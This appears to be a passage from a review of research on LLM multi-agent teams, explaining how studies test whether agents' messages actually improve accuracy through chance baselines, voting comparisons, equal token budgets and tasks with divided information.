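They used three models and three test sets. Who&When contributed 121 naturally occurring failures that human experts had traced to one agent. The researchers planted the faults in the other two sets. RehabTeam simulates a clinic that treats children with walking difficulties and provided 150 trials per model. TradingAgents has twelve agents that make investment decisions and provided 102. The table gives the average change in accuracy from each added step, in percentage points.

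| Test set | Writing an assessment | Reading the others' | Questioning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Who&When | −3.0 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| RehabTeam | +12.9 | −2.0 | −14.9 |
| TradingAgents | +16.0 | −36.9 | +13.4 |
| Average | +8.6 | −12.9 | +0.4 |

Writing an assessment helped mainly because agents accused fewer components. On TradingAgents, GPT-OSS-20B agents accused an average of 7.6 of the 15 possible components when voting from the log, and 0.5 after writing an assessment. More than half of them then accused no component, and most of the remaining votes were right.

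The harm from sharing comes almost entirely from TradingAgents, the only set where it was statistically significant. A data feed there contained an obvious but harmless fault, and many agents mentioned it in their assessments. After reading these, agents often kept the real culprit in their vote but added the "Fundamentals Analyst", which used that feed. So many did this that the innocent analyst often won the vote. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 36.3%, and the share of unanimous votes rose from zero to 55%. Agents recovered some of the lost accuracy by questioning one another, but they were still less accurate than agents that had never shared their assessments.

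Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also report that in all nine combinations of model and test set, voting after a private assessment beat a single model that read the whole log. Eight of the differences were significant. But the voting method had an advantage because it selects as many culprits as there actually were, whereas the single model had to decide how many to name. This doesn't affect the comparison between versions with and without sharing. The private version also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single model on the two sets with planted faults.

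These votes are still judgements of finished runs. *EDGE* (2026) instead tests how one type of error leads to another by repairing errors and rerunning the team. It draws an arrow from one type to another only if repairing the earlier error reduces the later one. Repairing the types of error that had many such arrows prevented more later errors than repairing the later ones directly. Because the arrows connect types of error instead of agents, they don't identify the message that carried a mistake from one agent to the next.

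## Comparing a team with chance and with agents that do not talk

Another way to test whether messages help is to compare a team's accuracy with that of a system whose agents do not exchange messages. This does not require access to individual messages, but what the result means depends on which system is chosen for comparison.

| Baseline | What could explain a team's advantage over it |
|---|---|
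| The same team, run again | Chance |
| One agent, one call | Messages, several attempts or more computation |
| One agent with the team's token budget | Messages, several attempts or different prompts |
| Independent agents whose answers go to a vote | Messages, or more computation if the budgets differ |
| The same team with its links cut | Messages |

Cutting the links between agents is the best way to isolate the effect of communication. Each agent keeps its role and makes the same number of calls, but rereads its own earlier output instead of the other agents' messages. The team then reaches its final answer in the usual way. This works well for debates, where every agent can answer the question alone. An agent that writes the answer from other agents' notes may behave abnormally without them, as in other ablations.

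### How much results vary by chance

Before crediting messages with a gain, a researcher needs to know how much two runs differ when messages can't have affected them. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured this on τ²-bench retail, a customer-service benchmark. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders in a database, and passes if the database ends up in the right state. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer.

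The agent attempted each of 100 tasks twice. After a failed attempt, the software stored the agent's last three actions as a warning for the next attempt. In a design called "pull", the second attempt started with a summary of these warnings in the prompt. In a design called "intercept", the software showed a warning only when the agent repeated a stored action. In a third condition, the agent never saw the warnings.

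On the first attempt the store is empty, so neither design can affect the result. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call such conditions configuration-equivalent and use the gaps between them to estimate a noise floor, the size of difference that can arise without coordination. They ran the whole experiment twice and found these gaps in the first-attempt pass rate, in percentage points.

| Comparison | First run | Second run | Both runs |
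|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pull minus no store | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |
| No store minus intercept | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Pull minus intercept | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |

The 18-point gap in the first run had a p-value of 0.012 after correction for three comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Without the second run, the gap would have looked like a significant advantage for one design, although no warning had yet reached any agent.

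The paper's range of −3 to +18 points runs from the lowest to the highest of the six single-run gaps and is not a confidence interval. The gaps aren't independent, because the third row is the sum of the other two. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy regard only the comparison between no store and intercept as strictly configuration-equivalent, because the code for pull still runs when the store is empty, even though it returns the prompt unchanged. For that comparison, the two runs together give a gap of 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12.

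Much of the variation probably comes from the conversations. In a check of ten tasks, the first requests to the model were identical in all three conditions. But the simulated customer may phrase its opening message differently from run to run, which changes the rest of the conversation. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also reran each condition on 30 tasks and found gaps of at most 3.3 points. They treat this as an upper limit on the randomness of the model service itself. But 3.3 points is one task out of 30, and such a small sample can't establish so tight a limit.

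The noise floor also depends on the number of tasks. In the strict comparison, the two conditions had different outcomes on 29% of tasks. At that rate, the 95% margin for a difference is about 11 points with 100 tasks and about 3 points with 1,000. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy list ten published gains from coordination, seven of which are smaller than 12 points. They use the list to motivate their work, not to judge those systems, and some of the gains may well exceed the noise in the original experiments, which were larger.

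### Testing a gain question by question

To test whether chance could explain a gain, a researcher can again compare results question by question and look only at the answers that changed. Suppose a team answers 100 questions with and without messages. The messages repair 8 answers and spoil 2, a gain of 6 points. If they had no average effect, each of the ten changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least eight repairs is

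(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.055

The three numbers in the numerator are the numbers of ways to get eight, nine and ten repairs among ten changes, and 1,024 is the number of possible sequences. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the probability to 0.11. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the experiment hasn't established a gain.

The same 6-point gain could be much stronger or weaker evidence. Chance would be very unlikely to explain 80 repairs and 20 losses among 1,000 questions, but 40 repairs and 34 losses among 100 questions would give a p-value of about 0.56.

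Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used this test on second attempts, when the store could contain warnings. All three conditions passed 54 of the 100 tasks. The researchers then looked only at tasks that both of the compared conditions had failed on the first attempt, because only these had warnings to pass on. There were 28 such tasks for pull and no store. Pull alone passed 2, no store alone passed 6, and the results were the same on the other 20. That leaves 8 informative pairs, and even a 7 to 1 split among them would have a p-value of 0.07. The other two comparisons had 10 and 17 informative pairs. None of the three showed a significant difference, but they could easily have missed a useful one.

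Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that a paired experiment needs about 249 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, and about 1,003 for a 5-point gain. The retail benchmark has only 114 public tasks.

The size of chance gaps also varies with the model and the type of task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 retail tasks, pull was about 17 points behind no store on the first attempt, before pull could have any effect, and 23 points ahead on the second. With Haiku on 30 airline tasks, the first-attempt gaps were close to zero. So a noise floor measured on one benchmark can't serve as a standard for others.

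### Voting without discussion

Even when a team's advantage over one agent is too large to be chance, it may come from having several answers to choose from. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated this effect from the effect of discussion. Five agents running on the same model answered a question independently, and the researchers took a majority vote over their answers. The agents then read one another's answers and revised their own for several rounds, after which the researchers took a second vote.

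They tested three kinds of debate: one in which each agent read the answers of all the others, one in which each agent read the answers of only some of the others, and one in which a central agent combined the answers in every round. The table gives average accuracy (%) on seven benchmarks after two rounds of discussion.

| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
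| Vote over the five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, all agents linked | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, fewer links | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate with a central agent | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The vote led on average with both models, even though it used less computation (five answers, compared with 15 in a two-round debate without a central agent). In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reanalysis of other debates, described earlier, a vote over the first answers also led.

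Qwen's result, however, is due to one benchmark, arithmetic, on which the vote scored 99% and the fully linked debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, that debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote stayed ahead even without arithmetic, at 69.7% compared with 67.4% for the debate with fewer links. Debate also did better than the vote on some individual benchmarks, such as CommonsenseQA, where the fully linked Qwen team scored 85.7% and the vote 83.0%.

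### Why discussion may leave the average belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model that represents an agent's belief as one positive number for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's number divided by the sum of all the numbers. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's number for each agent that chose that answer, counting itself and the agents it can see.

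Suppose two agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each has a 0.60 chance of being right. If both answer correctly in the first round, their counts become 5 and 2, and their belief in the right answer rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. The counts are updated the same way when one or both agents answer wrongly.

| First-round answers | Probability | Belief after one round | Average belief after two rounds |
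|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both right | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One right | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Both wrong | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Average over all cases | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The second round can also move the belief either way. After two right answers, for example, the belief rises to 7/9 with probability 25/49, and falls to 6/9 with probability 20/49 or 5/9 with probability 4/49. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average 5/7, the belief before the round. The belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A single discussion can make agents more or less likely to be right, but over many discussions the changes average to zero.

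The proof relies on strong assumptions. Agents only count answers and give each one the same weight, whether or not it is right, so a convincing argument has no more influence than a bare guess. Each agent's belief must also equal the average belief of the agents it can see, as it does when identical agents all see one another.

Voting can still help, because a majority can outvote independent mistakes. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right on 68.3% of yes-or-no questions. In the model, if they start with the numbers 3 and 2 and exchange answers once before voting, this falls to 66.7%. Their average accuracy stays at 60%, but they are more often wrong together, so the vote corrects fewer mistakes.

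Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed across rounds, as the theory predicts. Their arithmetic results, however, suggest that discussion sometimes lowered accuracy. A single Qwen agent was right on 81.4% of the problems, but the majority answer after three rounds of fully linked debate was right on only 67%. A vote would be unlikely to score that low if the agents had kept their original average accuracy.

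The researchers also tested two ways to favour correct answers. In one, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous majority, and in the other, it adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Each raised Qwen's two-round average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote. When the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, the average reached 82.9% after five rounds. An answer key isn't available in practice, but the result shows how much accuracy the agents could gain if they could recognize right answers.

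### When discussion does better than a vote

Later papers drop the assumption that right and wrong answers have equal influence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) lets agents state their confidence and gives confident answers more weight. If agents tend to be more confident when they are right, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the two-agent example, counting each right answer as 2 and each wrong one as 1 would raise the average belief from 0.60 to 0.65 in one round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents so that their private criticism of the discussion favours the truth, which has a similar effect.

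*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* shows that a more varied set of first answers can raise the probability of success before the discussion starts. This improves the final accuracy without changing how agents respond to one another, so the improvement shouldn't be attributed to the messages.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues, who model debate as inference about underlying concepts and prove conditions under which it beats a majority vote. Their theory doesn't contradict the one above, because the two make different assumptions about what agents learn from messages.

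Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the gain over a vote into three parts:

gain = recovered answers + newly correct answers − spoiled answers

Discussion can recover a right answer that at least one agent had at the start but the vote missed, produce a newly correct answer that no agent had at first, or spoil an answer that the vote had right. Suppose a vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, and at least one agent has the right answer on 12 of the other 30. If discussion recovers 6 of those 12, solves 1 of the remaining 18 and spoils 4 of the 70, the gain is 6 + 1 − 4 = 3 points.

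Discussion can also lead agents to abandon right answers that it might have spread to the rest of the team. Zhao and colleagues ran four versions of Qwen3-4B with slightly different weights on 300 questions. At the start, at least one agent was right on 84.0% of the questions, and the vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. The vote gained 4 points because agents moved towards right answers, but on about 8% of the questions, every agent that was right at first gave up its answer.

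Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary debate with a vote over 20 independent answers, which they treat as having the same budget. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% accuracy and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of debate's advantage with Qwen came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which the vote scored 30% and debate 50%. Without that set, the average advantage would be about 0.8 points. They repeated the debates with five random seeds to compare ways of choosing agents, not to test debate against voting, so the repeats don't show how much of debate's advantage was due to chance.

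Another of their experiments comes closer to cutting the links. Both before and after discussion, they chose a final answer by a vote followed by a language model's judgement. Before discussion, this method raised average accuracy only from 76.09% to 76.45%. After three rounds of discussion, accuracy reached 78.52%, so the final judgement alone can't explain the gain. But the agents also had three more chances to answer, so only a version with the links cut would show how much of the 2.07-point gain came from messages.

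The agents responded to the quality of an argument, which contradicts the assumption that they only count answers. Zhao and colleagues gave them right and wrong arguments of equal length, with all stated answers removed. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the agents favoured the right answer more strongly after the right argument than after the wrong one. However, in the medical experiment by Li and colleagues, full reasoning persuaded almost as many receivers when it was wrong as when it was right.

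### One agent with the same token budget

A vote measures what several agents achieve without talking, but a developer may also want to know whether one agent would do better with the team's whole budget. Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five team designs under the same limits on thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. These are average accuracies, in percent, over four models and two benchmarks of multi-step questions. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, each agent passes its result to the next, and a final agent combines the results.

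| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Sequential team |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 |

A limit of 100 tokens leaves too little room for useful reasoning. The teams led at this limit, possibly because their agents still wrote several visible messages, which may not have counted towards it. With 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average, although debate nearly matched it.

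The researchers gave the systems the same limit on thinking tokens, but the systems didn't use the same number. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 220 to 290 thinking tokens as a single agent and about 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The team did worse than the single agent despite using roughly twice as many.

Tran and Kiela's error analysis gives enough detail for a paired test. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, the Gemini team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed, and the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team missed. The single agent's lead of 4.4 percentage points has a p-value of about 0.0003. With Qwen3-30B, the counts were 60 and 96, a lead of 3.1 points with a p-value of about 0.005.

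With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, however, debate scored higher on MuSiQue than the standard single agent at every token limit, for example 47.0% compared with 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela count systems as statistically indistinguishable when their confidence intervals overlap, but a paired test can detect a difference even when the intervals overlap. A single agent prompted to analyse the question at greater length reached 45.5%, so much of the gap may be due to how the standard agent used its budget.

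Teams also did better when the input text was badly damaged. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the input tokens with random ones, a single Qwen3-30B agent did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team did clearly better. Splitting the work into steps may make it easier to separate useful text from misleading text, though this comparison doesn't show whether one agent following the same steps would have done as well.

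According to Tran and Kiela, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) concluded that, at equal computation, agent teams help mainly with weaker models or harder tasks, and that the gains can reverse as models improve. In Tran and Kiela's own experiments, each system started with the whole question, so their results may not apply when the facts are divided among agents.

### The same information with different links

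A team can also beat a single agent because it has read more. If five agents each search the web, they may find facts that one agent with one search would miss, and the extra information would look like a benefit of coordination.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to rule out this explanation. They tested five team designs with the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and basic prompt, and limited every call to 1,500 output tokens. The teams estimated the probabilities of events listed on Polymarket, a betting market. The outcomes of these events became known only after the model's training data ended. The teams could look up past prices but couldn't search the web.

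The researchers scored the forecasts on 100 markets with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 0.8 for an event that happened scores 0.04.

| Design | Brier score | Tokens per market |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Independent agents, averaged | 0.159 | 15,362 |
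| Planner with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Agents that must converge | 0.181 | 15,113 |

Debate scored worse than the independent agents and used more than twice as many tokens, but none of the ten paired tests between designs had a p-value below 0.05. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming a difference of the size they saw between debate and independent agents would take around 2,000 markets or more. No design beat the market price, which scored 0.152 and which every agent could have copied as its forecast.

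The experiment holds access to information constant, but not computation. The paper's introduction lists the token budget per question among the fixed conditions, but according to the methods section, total tokens vary because each design uses a different amount. Letting the totals vary is reasonable for a developer choosing between complete designs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of messages, since the sequential team's small lead over the independent agents could come from using 3.6 times as many tokens.

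The agents that had to converge used almost the same number of tokens as the independent ones. Both designs had three agents, so a second round should have made the converging team use more. Its agents may usually have agreed closely enough to stop after their first forecasts, or a safety limit may have stopped them. The paper says no design reached its limit of 12,000 tokens per question, yet every design's average is above 15,000. Until someone checks the published records, the converging team's poor score is weak evidence that discussion harmed the forecasts.

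Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, compared what agents write under five designs. All five had three agents and three rounds, which makes differences between the designs easier to see. Two designs were sequences of agents, one was a debate with a judge, and in the other two the agents shared all their answers and revised them. A language model labelled each part of a response as an answer, reasoning, verification, a reference to another agent's work or a statement that the answer was unchanged.

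With Qwen2.5-Coder on general questions, 36% of responses in the debate referred to another agent's work. In the two designs where agents shared all their answers, only about 1% did, and in one of the sequences none did. Designs with many links between agents can therefore produce very little explicit discussion, though the agents may have used messages without mentioning them.

Chun and Ahmed then replaced one category of text at a time with mask tokens and found that removing reasoning or verification significantly lowered performance. This suggests that those parts matter once a team depends on messages, although the masks themselves may have disturbed the agents, as empty or scrambled messages may. The test doesn't show whether the complete team would beat independent agents. Chun and Ahmed also report that adding the missing kinds of information corrected up to 86.2% of failed cases,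 but that figure needs to be compared with the rate when irrelevant text is added.

### Teams that beat no baseline

A team that does no better than any of these baselines may still use its messages, because their useful and harmful effects can cancel out, as they did in some of the replacement experiments. Tran and Kiela's sequential team lost to the single agent overall but correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent missed. The right answer appeared in the team's reasoning on 42% of those questions and in the single agent's on 12.5%.

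Messages can change a team's answers without changing its accuracy, so a researcher can count changed answers as well as correct ones. Suppose two runs of the same team differ on 150 of 1,000 questions, while the team and a version whose agents cannot exchange messages differ on 250. The 100 additional differences suggest that the messages affected the team's answers, even if both versions are equally accurate.

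## Tasks that no agent can solve alone

If one agent could have answered a question alone, a team's correct answer doesn't show that the messages contributed to it. A researcher can remove most of this ambiguity by giving each agent only some of the facts needed to answer. If the team then scores higher than any agent could without hearing from the others, information must have passed between them.

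### The best score without talking

Suppose two agents each receive a random digit from 0 to 9, and the team has to give the last digit of their sum. An agent that holds a 7 can't narrow down the answer, because the other digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, and each gives a different answer. Without communicating, the team can therefore expect to score at most 10%. If it gets 90 of 100 questions right, at least one agent must have learned something about the other's digit.

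Even when the facts are divided between agents, one agent may be able to guess the answer from its own fact. Suppose the team instead has to say whether the sum is 10 or more. An agent that holds a 9 can answer "yes" and be right 90% of the time, and an agent that holds a 0 can answer "no" and always be right. Averaged over all ten digits, the best score without communicating is 75%, so a team's score of 75% would be no evidence that its agents communicated.

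The agents must also have no other way to get the missing facts. Random digits and made-up names work well because a model can't have memorized them. Questions that require joining several facts, such as those in MuSiQue, don't qualify if every agent can read all the documents. Private prompts also have to stay private, and in some of the coding runs described earlier they didn't.

A low score on such a task is hard to interpret, although a high score is strong evidence that the messages contributed to the answer. On HiddenBench, a set of group decision tasks in which the facts are divided among the agents, teams reached 30.1% accuracy across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Chu and Shen (2026) cite this result in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* and ask at which step such teams fail. They distinguish three requirements, any of which a team may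 fail to meet: the message format must include everything the answer requires (sufficiency), the sender must choose the right facts (selection), and the receiver must use them correctly (utilization).

### When a format leaves out the answer

In one of their examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. Both types are equally likely. If each agent reports only the probability that the connectors match, both will correctly report 50%, whatever they have seen. No reader could tell from these two reports whether the connectors match, but it would be obvious if each agent had named the connector it knew about.

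Chu and Shen generate their tasks from known probabilities, so they can calculate the correct forecast for any set of facts and don't need a judge. They score forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. The information lost by exchanging probabilities instead of facts is

Δ = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*)

Here *Y* is the answer, *S* is what all the agents know, *U* is all their private facts and *P* is the set of probabilities that the agents correctly work out from their own facts. *H* is the remaining entropy, which equals the average log loss of the best possible forecast. In the connector example, a 50% forecast has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and a reader who knows both types has a loss of zero, so Δ is 0.693.

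In other tasks, sharing probabilities can be enough. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three know the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time. If the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent should estimate the odds of a fault at 3 × 7/3 = 7 to 1. Multiplying the three estimates gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97%, the same probability that someone who saw all the evidence would reach. With this correction, two Qwen3.5 models (9 and 27 billion parameters) recovered the right probability in all 32 combinations of readings.

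The correction didn't help in a longer version of the order task, in which the product also had to meet capacity and temperature requirements. Corrected probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60 (73%), while a reader that received the specifications got all 60 right. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, and neither agent's own facts ever make compatibility more likely than not. An agent that always answered "not compatible" would be right 72% of the time without any messages, about as often as with the corrected probabilities. Both Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities correctly, so the errors came from the message format.

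### Choosing facts and using them

To test selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual with 16 or 64 error codes, half of which required a repair. A second agent knew which code had occurred. The messages could contain at most 64 tokens in total, too few to list every row of the manual separately. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100, where guessing would get about 50.

| What the agents sent | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
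|---|---:|---:|
| Probabilities only | 52 | 52 |
| As many rows as fit, chosen by a fixed rule | 74 | 74 |
| Rows the model chose without knowing the code | 66 | 69 |
| The code first, then the row for it | 100 | 100 |

The models did worse than the fixed rule because they sent fewer rows. The rule sent seven, while the smaller model sent 2.8 on average and the larger one 4.9. The row that the reader needed arrived in 29 cases with the rule, 10 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one.

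Asking first was unnecessary when the manual was written more compactly. A 64-row manual fit within the limit as a string of hexadecimal digits, and the larger model answered all 50 sampled questions correctly from a single delivery.

With a longer manual of 1,024 rows and a limit of 256 tokens, the reader received the complete manual and the code but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and changed nothing else in the prompt, it answered all 25. The reader had the facts both times, so the three errors came from how it used them.

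Chu and Shen give no overall share of failures for each step, but they checked which facts reached the reader in several conditions.

| Task and condition | Errors | What went wrong |
|---|---:|---|
| Order, probabilities exchanged | 16 of 60 | The format left out the facts |
| Order, discussion, 9B model | 10 of 60 | A needed fact was missing in every case |
| Order, discussion, 27B model | 7 of 60 | A needed fact was missing in every case |
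| Manual, code sent first or discussion, 9B model | 18 of 600 | The reader never received the code |
| Manual of 1,024 rows, 27B model | 3 of 25 | The reader had everything it needed |

In the discussions about orders, the missing facts were partly due to the models' instructions. The first speaker had three relevant facts and enough allowance to send them all, but its instructions suggested sending at most two. The same models answered all of these cases correctly when they received all the facts.

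The agent running a third model, Gemma-4-E4B, often failed to ask, leaving out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. The team got 35 answers right, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. The answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the code and the right row arrived.

In these experiments, most errors happened before the reader had the facts. But the design made the facts easier to use than they would be in ordinary conversation. Agents chose facts by number and software copied the values, so a sender couldn't misstate a fact or bury it in a long argument.

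### From two agents to a hundred

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, reach a different conclusion about where teams fail. They divided the data for 30 computing tasks equally among 2 to 100 agents, which could send messages to one agent, broadcast to everyone or use shared files. The tasks have three levels:

- Level I tasks combine one result from each agent, such as finding the largest number in the whole set.
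- Level II tasks depend mainly on neighbouring shares, such as calculating a running total.
- Level III tasks may require data from every agent, such as sorting the whole list.

The success rate is the share of agents that submit the right answer. These are the averages, in percent, over all tasks and ways of communicating.

| Agents | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
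| 2 | 61.2 | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 48.5 | 28.0 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 39.9 | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 19.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 18.1 | 6.4 | 1.3 |

The total amount of data grew with the team, so larger teams also had a harder problem. To separate the effect of more data from the effect of dividing it, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to one GPT-OSS-120B agent. It succeeded on 80% to 97% of tasks, depending on the level, when given the amount of data for two agents, and on 10% to 20% when given the amount for 100. Teams did worse than the single agent at every size. It is uncertain exactly how much dividing the data lowered the success rate, because the paper reports two different averages for two-agent GPT-OSS-120B teams, about 62% in this comparison and 34.4% in its main results.

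The claim that teams fail after exchanging the facts is based mainly on a second score, partial correctness, which gives credit for nearly correct answers. The table shows the success rate, with partial correctness in brackets, both in percent.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.0 (88.0) | 35.1 (59.7) | 11.7 (27.9) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4 (56.8) | 14.5 (35.3) | 8.8 (22.7) |
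| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.7 (44.4) | 2.9 (11.9) | 1.0 (1.5) |

Liu and colleagues interpret DeepSeek-V3.1's 26-point gap on Level I as a sign that agents had nearly all the information but couldn't combine it. They call this the communication-reasoning gap.

An agent can be nearly right while missing some of the data. At Level I, partial correctness counts answers within a certain distance of the truth, so an agent that has heard from 90 of 100 others can estimate an average closely and still get it wrong. At Level III, the score is based on the longest part of the answer in the right order, allowing for gaps. A randomly shuffled list of 100 numbers usually contains about 16 in ascending order. The largest teams scored 8% to 16% at this level, without a single success, which is weak evidence that they had gathered the facts.

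The logs provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues used software rules and two human annotators to classify failures, and their percentages imply a sample of 301 runs, 153 of them successful. If the successful runs had none of the listed faults, the other 148 break down as follows, with some runs in more than one category:

- In 112 runs (76%), an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough others.
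- In 90 runs (61%), agents submitted different answers.
- In 86 runs (58%), an agent that had received all the data calculated the wrong answer.

Only the last category clearly places the failure after the exchange. Such failures are common. In one case, an agent received all the data but submitted 619 instead of 620. Agents stopped too early even more often. One submitted a checksum that depended on every number when it had data from only 28 of the 100 agents.

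Silo-Bench also doesn't report the best score agents could get without communicating, which matters for some of its easier tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents always found the majority choice when the votes were divided among them, even in teams of 100. But an agent can find the majority from its own share if those votes resemble the whole set. Success on the checksum task would be much better evidence that messages had worked, because one missing number usually changes the answer. The same model succeeded on that task only 6.1% of the time.

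### Three directors and one builder

In Silo-Bench every agent had to find the answer itself, but in *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) three agents, the directors, guide a fourth, the builder. Each director sees one wall of a target structure made of coloured blocks. The builder sees the directors' messages and the unfinished structure, and makes one move per turn for 20 turns. *CRAFT* tested 15 models as directors, with GPT-4o-mini as the builder.

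A director can give a clear and accurate instruction that still doesn't help the team, for example if another director describes the same block or gives a conflicting instruction. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o-mini to score each director's private reasoning and message, and whether all the messages in a turn together gave the builder enough information for a correct move.

The first two scores were almost the same whether or not the builder went on to make a correct move, but the joint score was much lower on turns when the builder didn't. Better individual messages also didn't lead to better structures. Proprietary models averaged 0.64 for their messages, compared with 0.50 for open models, but made less progress on the structures (0.39 versus 0.53).

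One reason is that many directors asked the builder to remove blocks too often. In one game, two directors running on Qwen-32B kept asking the builder to remove an orange block from the bottom layer, when it was actually on the middle layer. The builder wasted three turns following their instructions, so the messages affected its behaviour but made the result worse.

The joint score is less independent of the outcome than the other scores. Its judge receives the correct moves and the builder's explanation of its move, and is asked whether the builder understood the directors. The judge of individual messages receives neither the correct moves nor the explanation, so part of the contrast could come from this difference in information. The joint score also doesn't rank teams well. Gemini-3-Flash made the most progress of any model but had the lowest joint score, 0.36, while DeepSeek-Lite had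 the highest, 0.62, and made less progress than most open models.

CRAFT has a more basic problem as evidence that messages help. On each turn, the builder receives a list of up to five moves that software has checked against the target. A builder that ignored the directors and always picked a move from the list would never place a wrong block. After 20 turns, it would have filled at least 20 of the 21 to 25 positions in each structure, which is at least 80%, while the best team completed 71.6%. Although no director has the whole target, the list gives the builder much of the information that the directors were supposed to communicate.

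### Removing messages from an open-ended game

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation in ALEM, a survival game where a team of three explores, collects materials, makes tools and fights. Some targets require several agents to act at the same moment. Others are handovers, in which one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time. The coordination score is the percentage of the maximum reward that the team earns on these joint targets, and the base score is the equivalent percentage for the rest of the game.

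The researchers removed one ability at a time on the hardest setting. They switched reasoning off for Gemma 4 31B, but could only turn it down to its lowest level for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Condition | Gemini: coordination | Gemini: base | Gemma: coordination | Gemma: base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
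| Less or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing messages caused the largest fall in coordination for both models. Gemini lost 12.2 points, more than two thirds of its coordination score, and Gemma lost 5.0. The base score changed much less and rose slightly for Gemma. If removing messages had simply confused the agents, both scores should have fallen.

In a sample of messages labelled by another model, 36% of Gemini's messages coordinated the timing of an action, compared with 22% of Gemma's. Gemini also more often proposed a shared target or told a teammate what to do. These differences fit Gemini's larger loss in the ablation, but Tessera and colleagues did not replace messages with ones from another moment in the game, so the ablation can't show which content mattered.

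Teams without messages still earned some coordination reward. Agents can see nearby teammates and their health and roles, and some joint targets give a smaller reward to an agent that acts alone. Unlike the example with two digits, this task has no calculated limit on what a team could achieve without messages, so the baseline is the same team's score without them.

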